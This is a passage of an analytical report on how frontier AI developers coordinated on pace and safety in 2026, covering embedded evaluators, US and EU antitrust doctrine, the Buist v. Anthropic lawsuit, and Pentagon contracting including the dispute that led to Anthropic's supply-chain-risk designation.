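| "Pacing the Frontier", July | 1,324 employees | Endorsement | Who signed |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Matching promises | Evaluators' published findings, less redactions |
| White House Accord, September | Five developers and Nvidia | Agreement, not legally binding | Whether a company has an auditor and a board committee |
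| Paris declaration, November | Ten AI companies, six governments | Agreement with no clear enforcement | What the companies disclose about their models |
| Training pause, September | OpenAI | Alone | OpenAI's own account |
| Six-week training delay | Anthropic | Alone | Little from outside; an evaluator with access might confirm it |
| Hold on new releases | Anthropic | Alone | Whether a new model is on sale |
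| 14-day wait before research use | Anthropic | Alone | Little from outside; an evaluator with access might confirm it |
| Perplexity scores | OpenAI | Alone | The scores, but not the internal code behind them |
| Limits on superintelligence | Proposed by OpenAI | No agreement yet | Nothing |

Embedded evaluators matter most here because they could see what rivals cannot. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot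 veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public. Other evaluators have weaker terms, and SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Under this arrangement, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is close to what the parties to a pacing agreement would need to know. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, because a slowdown would fail if inspectors' reports helped everyone else go faster. But rivals and the public must then rely on METR's judgement, and METR wrote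 that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Six researchers may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He thought the six would spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

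Evaluators also need staff who will speak to them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote that their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang says she coined the term "pacing". This is their account of a dispute, and they acknowledge that there are others. But if staff were afraid to speak, any inspection would be less likely to find a secret training run.

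### Who would set the pace

Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he objected to letting the companies set the pace, especially when Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei partly addressed this objection in his second essay. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he would let public agencies block Anthropic's own models.

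Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, then attacked that answer. He argued that Amodei had said a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off, and that the incumbents would write the rules and "close the club behind them". The first charge is stronger, since an agency that can stop any developer's training is a single point of control, and Amodei's outline includes only a defined administrative process to restrain it. The second fits Amodei's proposal less well, because he opposes a federal law that would override stricter state laws and would keep developers liable for harm even if they had complied with the rules. A company that only wanted protection would usually ask for that federal law and for immunity when it complied.

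Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan attack published on the conservative opinion site, claims that the auditors would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic's circle. Anthropic answers that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it. METR published how much Anthropic had redacted, which is some evidence of independence. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and the accord does not provide for a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A developer can therefore look for a lenient auditor.

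thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attacked the proposals for doing too little. He doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that an unwilling company could not game, and thinks the promise of employee-like access has already fallen short in practice. He also doubts the race to the top, because a company that stays at the frontier to set a good example also pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei admits the tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. thezvi also wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, since Amodei's main objection to pausing is that authoritarian states might get there first.

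The charge that the Americans are forming a club has some basis in the case of Chinese developers. Amodei's second step covers only companies in democratic countries, and every signatory of the accord is American. He wants to talk with China about safety but also to keep restricting its access to chips. Chinese developers therefore have little reason to slow down for an arrangement that leaves them out and is meant to preserve the American lead.

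### A bloc, parallel choices or a request for regulation

The developers did not slow down at the same time, as a bloc coordinating its pace would have. OpenAI paused in September and Anthropic postponed its training run in November, each on its own initiative, and neither delay depended on what another developer did. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while its rivals were discussing how to slow down.

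The accord comes closer to a bloc because five competitors accepted the same four duties on the same day and agreed to keep meeting. But the duties cover safety controls, and a company can meet them all while training as fast as it can. The companies could begin to discuss pace at their regular meetings, which would make the antitrust questions behind the lawsuit over the developers' statements much harder to avoid.

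The 2026 record on pace consists mainly of requests. Amodei asked Congress to impose a speed limit, and Altman and Brockman asked rivals to agree on one. Amodei's request is easier to defend as a safety measure, because public officials would decide and the limit would bind companies that had never agreed to it. If rivals accepted OpenAI's request, they would form a bloc with OpenAI to coordinate pace, and no outsider would check whether its members were limiting danger or only competition. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree would be even harder than slowing down alone, and Google's autumn releases suggest that this was right.

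## Where antitrust law draws the line

Any agreement on pace among the American developers would have to comply with section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 federal statute that prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Section 1 applies only when at least two parties act together, so it does not cover a developer that decides alone to slow down, even if that developer hopes its rivals will follow. Rivals that violate section 1 risk prosecution, and customers who prove that an agreement cost them money can collect three times their loss.

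### Agreements and parallel choices

Rivals rarely put a cartel in writing, so courts usually have to infer one from behaviour. In 1934 the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. He demanded, among other things, that they stop cinemas from charging less than 25 cents for evening showings of the distributors' best films after the first run. The distributors largely complied. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the US Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the letter with one another. The Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew the others had received the same invitation, each risked losing business if it complied alone, and they went along with the plan.

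*Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) had the opposite outcome. A cinema in suburban Baltimore wanted to show new films first, but every distributor refused and kept first showings for downtown cinemas. The Court upheld a verdict for the distributors because each had its own reason to prefer the larger downtown audiences. It said it had never treated parallel behaviour as conclusive proof of an agreement. Lawyers call such behaviour conscious parallelism when each company knows what its rivals are doing and takes it into account. Tacit collusion, as economists describe it, is therefore mostly lawful in the United States.

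To prove a conspiracy, plaintiffs need what lawyers call plus factors, such as a motive to conspire, unusual communication between rivals, and conduct that would make no sense for a company unless its rivals did the same. The last is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies that collude tacitly also behave this way.

*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made it harder to start a case alleging an agreement between competitors. Telephone and internet customers claimed that the regional companies descended from the old AT&T monopoly had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. They quoted a chief executive who had said publicly that entering a neighbour's territory might make quick money but would not be right. The Court held that the complaint should be dismissed, because each company had an obvious reason to stay in its own territory and to expect its neighbours to do the same.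 Plaintiffs must now state facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand the defendants' internal records, which usually contain the best evidence of one.

### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Once plaintiffs have proved an agreement, how courts judge it depends on its type. Courts treat a few types, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal per se, so defendants cannot argue that the agreement did some good. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which requires plaintiffs to show first that the agreement substantially harmed competition in a defined market. Defendants can answer that it also benefited competition, and plaintiffs can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit.

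In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a court could treat a formal agreement among developers to pause as a limit on output and hold it illegal per se. He relies on the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that agreements to limit output are ordinarily illegal per se. But the Court did not apply the per se rule in that case, because college football teams cannot play without agreeing on some rules. It examined the limits on televised games under the rule of reason and still struck them down. AI developers can supply their products without one another's help, so they would find it harder to avoid the per se rule.

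The rule of reason might not protect AI developers that coordinate either. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that bidding on price would lead to cheap, dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Defendants may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. The Court added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

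That last remark is a serious problem for AI developers. A collapsing bridge can kill people who did not hire the engineer, so developers would struggle to distinguish their case by arguing that an AI catastrophe would hurt people who never bought anything from them. Felstead thinks a court might still be more lenient towards pauses that depend on monitored safety tests, because the possible harm is so large and widespread.

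The developers' antitrust risk depends on how they arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and others working on similar models all pause. The table applies his reasoning and the cases above to several versions of a pause.

| What the developers do | Is there an agreement? | Position under section 1 |
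|---|---|---|
| One pauses alone | No | Lawful |
| Several pause after watching one another | Not on that evidence alone | Lawful without further evidence |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Arguably | Easier to defend, though one developer's failed test still stops another's work |
| All promise one another to pause | Yes | At risk of being illegal per se |
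| All pause because a statute requires it | No | Largely outside section 1 |

The measures that would make a joint pause trustworthy, such as inspections and penalties, would also prove a violation, because a plaintiff could use the documents describing them to show who agreed to what.

### The allegations in Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, four subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The Tribune's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face federal antitrust lawsuit* identifies them as Florida lawyers Charles Buist and Nick Spetsas, lawyer Cheyenne Hunt, and California resident Christine Bullock. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they are asking for triple damages and an injunction.

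The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their evidence consists entirely of press reports and executives' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted the same day as the acceptance. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

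The plaintiffs also cite the companies' legal caution as evidence against them. Amodei wrote that some conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs read the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a careful lawyer would suggest asking for permission even if the planned conversations were probably legal.

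The case resembles *Interstate Circuit* in that all the companies knew their rivals had received the same public invitation. But the film distributors did what the letter asked, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept releasing new models that autumn, and any delays were their own decisions.

It is also unclear what the companies agreed to, if anything. Altman's remark about not waiting referred to "the work of providing this confidence", meaning confidence that developers meet consistent safety requirements. Lehane's weeks of joint work could have been on the testing body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. Either could be cooperation on standards without any limit on speed, and under *Twombly* a sufficiently obvious innocent explanation can end a case.

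According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July and the employees' statement "Pacing the Frontier", which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement helps them argue that slowing would be against each company's interest unless the others slowed too, but an employee's signature does not normally commit a company. The evidence is weakest against SpaceXAI, which Lehane did not name among the companies working together. Hunt says that the companies had been meeting privately since July, and records of those meetings could decide the case if they exist and the plaintiffs obtain them.

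### The market, the harm and the latest filings

The plaintiffs would have to define a market under the rule of reason, though not under the per se rule, and the definition could decide the case. The four defendants would look powerful in a market for paid subscriptions to the best-known chatbots. They would look less so in a market that also included Meta, Chinese developers and open-weight models, because customers would have more ways to escape a slowdown. Meta is not a defendant, and Zuckerberg had responded to the call to slow down without endorsing it.

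The plaintiffs say the agreement makes a subscription worth less because subscribers pay the same for a product that improves more slowly. Courts accept that a loss of quality can harm consumers as much as a higher price can. Damages could be large even if each subscriber lost little. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 million people pay $20 a month and slower progress makes the service worth 5 per cent less to them. Each loses $1 a month, so together they lose $60 million in six months, which a court would triple to $180 million.

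Proving such a loss would be difficult because the plaintiffs would have to estimate which models the companies would have released without the agreement and how much subscribers would have valued them. They also sued so soon after the alleged agreement that there had been little time for losses to occur. An injunction is a more realistic aim, since plaintiffs can obtain one by showing a threat of harm.

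The first known dispute in the case was over arbitration. Many consumer contracts send disputes to private arbitration, where customers usually cannot sue as a class. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the others (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). This is a procedural success for the plaintiffs and does not mean the judge thinks there was an agreement.

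The developers now also face the opposite demand: on 12 November, a group of nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026). Both cases could succeed, because a company that stops because of a court order has not conspired with anyone.

### Whether a safety agreement harms competition

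Antitrust lawyers disagree about how to describe a joint slowdown. According to the French technology site Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued on LinkedIn that agreements which prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. He thinks the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. That doctrine allows competitors working on a useful joint project to accept limits on competition that are secondary to the project and reasonably necessary for it. For example, two companies that develop a product together may promise not to sell rival versions of it for a time.

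Lawrence's argument avoids the engineers' mistake because he claims that output would rise, not that competition is bad. But his claim depends on estimates that a judge would find hard to check. Suppose a six-month pause reduces the AI services that people would otherwise use over ten years by 5 per cent. Suppose also that without the pause there is a 20 per cent chance of an accident so bad that governments shut the industry down for four years, which would remove 40 per cent of the ten years' output. If the pause cuts that chance to 5 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of 6 per cent of output (15 per cent of 40), and total expected output rises slightly. If the pause cuts the chance only to 10 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of 4 per cent, and total expected output falls.

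It also matters what the main agreement is. If developers build common tests and some models are released later because they fail them, the delay is secondary. If the purpose is to slow down, there is little for the delay to be ancillary to. John Bergmayer, legal director of the consumer group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by talking about speed, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a consequence.

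Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and former second-in-command of the Antitrust Division, pointed to a different danger. Rivals that agreed not to deploy a safety measure could be charged with fixing quality, just as others are charged with fixing prices. Common safety standards usually set a minimum that developers are free to exceed. If developers also agreed not to exceed it, the agreement would protect them from competing on safety. Hunt makes nearly the same accusation when she calls the alleged deal "four corporations agreeing not to compete" on safety standards.

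In 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had illegally agreed to limit technical development. The companies had held technical meetings about systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. They could clean the exhaust better than the law required, but the Commission found that for more than five years they had an understanding not to compete to do so. They also shared details of the size of their AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel before a refill. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel. European law expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development, and this was the first time the Commission had treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel.

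The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, telling them that they could standardise the opening through which drivers fill the AdBlue tank, discuss the liquid's quality and jointly develop software to control the dose. This is a useful guide for AI developers. Joint tests and reporting formats resemble the standard filler opening, while a joint decision about how good the product will be resembles the agreement on tank sizes, to which the Commission objected.

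American carmakers had faced a similar accusation in 1969, when the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The companies settled the same year. The AI developers are more sympathetic defendants because they say they want to make their product safer, whereas the carmakers in both cases allegedly agreed to make one that was worse for the public. But the subscribers in *Buist* object to a limit on technical progress too, and the developers would need a court to accept that safety counts as quality and that capability does not always count.

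### The request for an exemption

An antitrust exemption lets rivals cooperate in ways that the law might otherwise punish. Amodei wrote in his essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Executives could use the narrow waiver to compare test results and the broad exemption to agree on release dates.

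Alford thinks the companies want an exemption because none of them wants to disarm alone, but other defenders of competition law argued in Clubic that any exemption would give established companies one more advantage over newcomers. The Trump administration agreed, describing the request as "moat-digging", or building a barrier against competitors. Sacks called it an election-season psychological operation and a pretext for a cartel. Trump rejected the premise, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also refused to support an exemption.

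The subscribers who are suing accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, a request that the protection for lobbying would cover anyway. They object that the companies went ahead without one. Altman's statement that OpenAI did not need to wait is defensible if the companies only share safety methods, since that kind of cooperation would probably pass the rule of reason, but it is risky if they also agreed on speed.

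Even if federal agencies promised not to sue the companies, state attorneys general could still bring their own cases, as Felstead points out, and so could private plaintiffs like the four in *Buist*. Protecting the companies from all of these suits would take an act of Congress.

The Federal Trade Commission has been examining AI companies for other reasons. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. The September calls for a slowdown therefore cannot have prompted it. The agency enforces consumer protection law as well as competition law, and a safety inquiry fits more naturally under consumer protection, for example if a company has misled customers about its safeguards.

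The FTC could still widen the inquiry to cover coordination. Unlike merger reviews, investigations into companies' conduct have no strict deadline and can last for years. Clubic notes that the developers might have to hand over millions of pages and preserve the devices of several hundred employees, even if the government found nothing. That prospect alone could discourage lawful safety work.

The FTC and the Justice Department have also opened a joint public inquiry into guidance on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024. Felstead reports that several submissions requested protection for AI developers' safety work. The inquiry concerns what the rules should be and involves no accusation against any company.

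### What antitrust law leaves alone

Even a successful *Buist* case would not affect most forms of bloc. If four developers each decide, without any agreement among them, to leave their prices alone, refuse the same customers or release new models once a year, they break no American antitrust law.

Lawyers have debated for decades whether antitrust law should punish companies that keep prices high together without explicitly agreeing to. Donald Turner, who later ran the Antitrust Division, argued in 1962 that a court could not sensibly order companies in a concentrated market to ignore how their rivals would react. Richard Posner, who later became a federal judge, replied in 1969 that such companies choose to keep prices high and that the law could punish them for it. American courts have mostly followed Turner, largely because it is hard to write a clear order telling a company to compete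 harder.

The FTC can reach slightly further than section 1 allows because the FTC Act also prohibits unfair methods of competition. In 2004 the head of Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a call the terms on which his company would end a price war. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, without claiming that the rival had accepted, and Valassis settled in 2006. A developer's public offer to slow down if its rivals do the same has a similar form. Anthropic made one in June 2026, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so. The FTC would have to decide whether to treat an offer about safety like an offer about prices. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the FTC Act.

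Ties through ownership and supply are also hard to challenge. A federal judge dismissed the antitrust claim in ChatGPT subscribers' lawsuit over Microsoft's control of OpenAI's computing but refused to send the case to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

Antitrust law deals even less with political power. Modern American courts ask whether conduct raised prices, reduced output or made products worse. In part of her complaint to the press, Hunt said that the companies' public agreement gave House Speaker Mike Johnson cover to send members home before they could pass binding AI rules. If that is true, the whole public lost something, but the loss was not an overcharge on a subscription, and no antitrust court could award damages for it. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) examines whether statutes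 designed for an economy of railroads and factories can deal with the competitive risks of AI. Even judges who understood the technology perfectly could do little about political influence.

European Union law partly addresses parallel conduct. The EU's treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position by "one or more" companies, so several companies can be dominant together, even without an agreement, if other links or the structure of the market lead them to act as one. In *Compagnie Maritime Belge* (2000), the EU's highest court agreed that members of a shipping group on the route between northern Europe and Zaire had abused such a position. They had scheduled ships close to the sailing dates of their only competitor, matched its prices and shared the losses.

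Collective dominance is legal in itself, so the Commission must also prove an abuse, such as driving out a rival or charging excessive prices. It has rarely used the rule outside merger cases. Without formal links between the developers, it would probably have to show that the three Airtours conditions hold, and at the end of 2026 the third fails because of competition from open-weight models. The rule could matter more if the leading developers used their joint position to cut the developers of those models off from chips or customers.

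## National-security contracts held side by side

Antitrust law applies to agreements between rivals, but a large customer can get rivals to act alike without any such agreement by asking each one separately for the same thing. The US government is well placed to do this. Since 2025 it has bought similar services from several frontier developers at once, and in 2026 it tried to put one standard clause into all its military AI contracts.

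### What the government buys and from whom

In July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. CDAO (2025) said the companies would develop AI agents for warfighting, intelligence, business and information systems. The contracts were to run for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). OpenAI's contract started with only about $2 million in funding.

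Civilian agencies can buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates for the whole government. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported that xAI announced its defence award together with the news that its products were available for purchase. In August and September 2025 the GSA announced deals for AI assistants at $1 per agency from OpenAI and Anthropic, 47 cents from Google and 42 cents from xAI. The later sellers undercut the earlier ones, so this was price competition of a sort, though the developers presumably charged so little to get agencies using their products. An agency that has built one assistant into its software will not switch so readily when the introductory price ends.

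The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, has looser ties with more companies. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to work on the Genesis Mission, President Trump's programme for using AI in science. These were memoranda of understanding, which record an intention to cooperate but do not commit the government to buy anything.

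On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that builds open-weight models. Officials did not disclose the contract values or which models would be deployed first, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026).

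| Date | Buyer | Frontier developers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Defense Department | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Up to $200 million each |
| August and September 2025 | GSA, for civilian agencies | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | $1 or less per agency |
| December 2025 | Energy Department | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, among 24 organisations | No purchase |
| May 2026 | Defense Department, classified networks | Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, with five other companies | Not disclosed |

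The contracts are small relative to the developers' revenue. If the Defense Department spent the whole $200 million evenly over two years, Anthropic would receive $100 million a year, or about 0.15 per cent of its revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The government is nearly the only buyer of classified military AI, but the developers could survive without that market. Any strong government leverage over them must therefore come from something other than the contract money.

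### How one buyer can align its suppliers

Developers set different usage policies, but a customer that buys models from several of them can replace those policies with one rule. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also directed the department to use models free from policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications.

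Hegseth also made suppliers easier to replace. He told managers to design systems so that another company can swap out a component without help from the prime contractor, the company that contracts with the government and manages the subcontractors. Future funding would depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. Vendors would have to deliver their newest models to the forces within 30 days of public release. A developer that wants this business therefore has good reason to match its rivals' terms and speed, even if it never speaks to them. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", so his department is unlikely to welcome a joint slowdown by developers.

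Officials also decide who can compete for secret work, because a developer's systems and staff need clearance first. They can compare every supplier's prices, failures and test results, which the suppliers themselves cannot do. Under an executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency runs voluntary tests of advanced models. Officials who found a weakness in one model could warn the other developers, which would make everyone safer. They could just as easily tell one developer how far ahead another is. Knowledge also moves when people change jobs. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

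Prices are harder to align in this way. Stigler expected collusion to be strongest against governments that open sealed bids in public, but the department kept the prices in the May agreements secret, so a developer could undercut its rivals without their knowing. The standard clause, however, is public, and every developer knows that the others face it too.

Suppose four developers share military work equally, and each share is worth 4. All four dislike one clause, and accepting it would do each developer 1 worth of damage in reputation and staff morale. If all four refused, the government would have to drop the clause and each would get 4. If only one refuses, it gets nothing and the others divide its share. If only one accepts, it takes all the work and gets 15. Each does better by accepting, whatever the others do, so all four accept and get 3. If the damage to one developer were 5 instead,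 it would refuse even if the other three accepted. To get that developer to accept, the government would need a penalty beyond the loss of the contract.

Antitrust law makes it harder for the developers to escape this trap. If they jointly refused to supply the government, they would risk losing in court, as a group of Washington lawyers did after refusing clients to get higher fees. But the Supreme Court has protected boycotts with political aims, such as a civil-rights boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi, so a refusal over surveillance might fare better. A developer that accepts the clause takes no such risk, because its agreement is only with its customer.

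### The terms that Anthropic refused

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted Claude for GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), officials objected to a clause that forbade customers to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for building autonomous weapons, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead.

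According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the department held that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate operations. The democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove a president but not a company's executives. The counterargument is that the law lags behind the technology. Combining commercial records on millions of people, for example, may be lawful only because nobody could do it cheaply when legislators wrote the rules.

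The government did more than choose another supplier. Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days later, on 27 February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for companies linked to foreign adversaries. The measures also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

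The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for much of its computing and revenue, and all three work for the Defense Department. If courts had let the ban stand in full, Anthropic might not have survived as a frontier developer.

### What the rivals did

OpenAI moved first, with Altman announcing on the night of 27 February that it had agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. Several hundred Google and OpenAI employees had tried to prevent this kind of outcome. In an open letter, they argued that the government was using each company's fear that the others would give in, and they asked their employers to hold the same limits as Anthropic. Google and SpaceX also signed classified agreements, and by May Anthropic was the only one of the four companies in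 the 2025 awards without such an agreement.

Replacing Claude still took months. In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that users of Maven, a military intelligence system from the software company Palantir, preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", whoever made it. A sole supplier has some power for as long as it takes the customer to replace it, and the department set out never to rely on a single supplier again.

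OpenAI's limits look similar to Anthropic's. In July it published principles for its military work, under which its contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Either the department accepted limits from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for demanding, or the two companies' similar wording restricts the department differently. For example, a ban on surveillance that is already illegal is compatible with "any lawful use" and adds no new restriction. Outsiders would need the full contracts to tell which explanation is right.

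In November, Michael said Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If so, Anthropic was refusing much more than its rivals were. Most accounts of the negotiations, however, mention only surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March, though she said the department did not have to use Claude and could move to other providers (Lin, 2026). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. She also rejected the department's fear that Anthropic could access models it had already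 delivered. She thought a real fear of sabotage was inconsistent with officials' willingness to compel Anthropic to supply them and their continuing discussions about its cybersecurity model, Mythos.

The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, which hears challenges under the second statute, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the label. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of military purchasing during a war. At the May hearing, two of the three judges stressed that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

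Those two judges upheld the label on 25 September. They reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that the department could reasonably fear it would alter the model to block work the contract allowed. The question under this statute was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not dispute Lin's conclusions, because their statute does not require the supplier to have a bad motive.

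On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The case was still open in late November.

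The Defense Department, which treats Anthropic as a security risk, can for now exclude Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other agencies may still buy it. In December Anthropic began offering Claude Mythos 5.2, a model for finding software flaws, to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that approved customers can use it even on work covered by American arms-export rules.

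### A bloc, or a state dividing one

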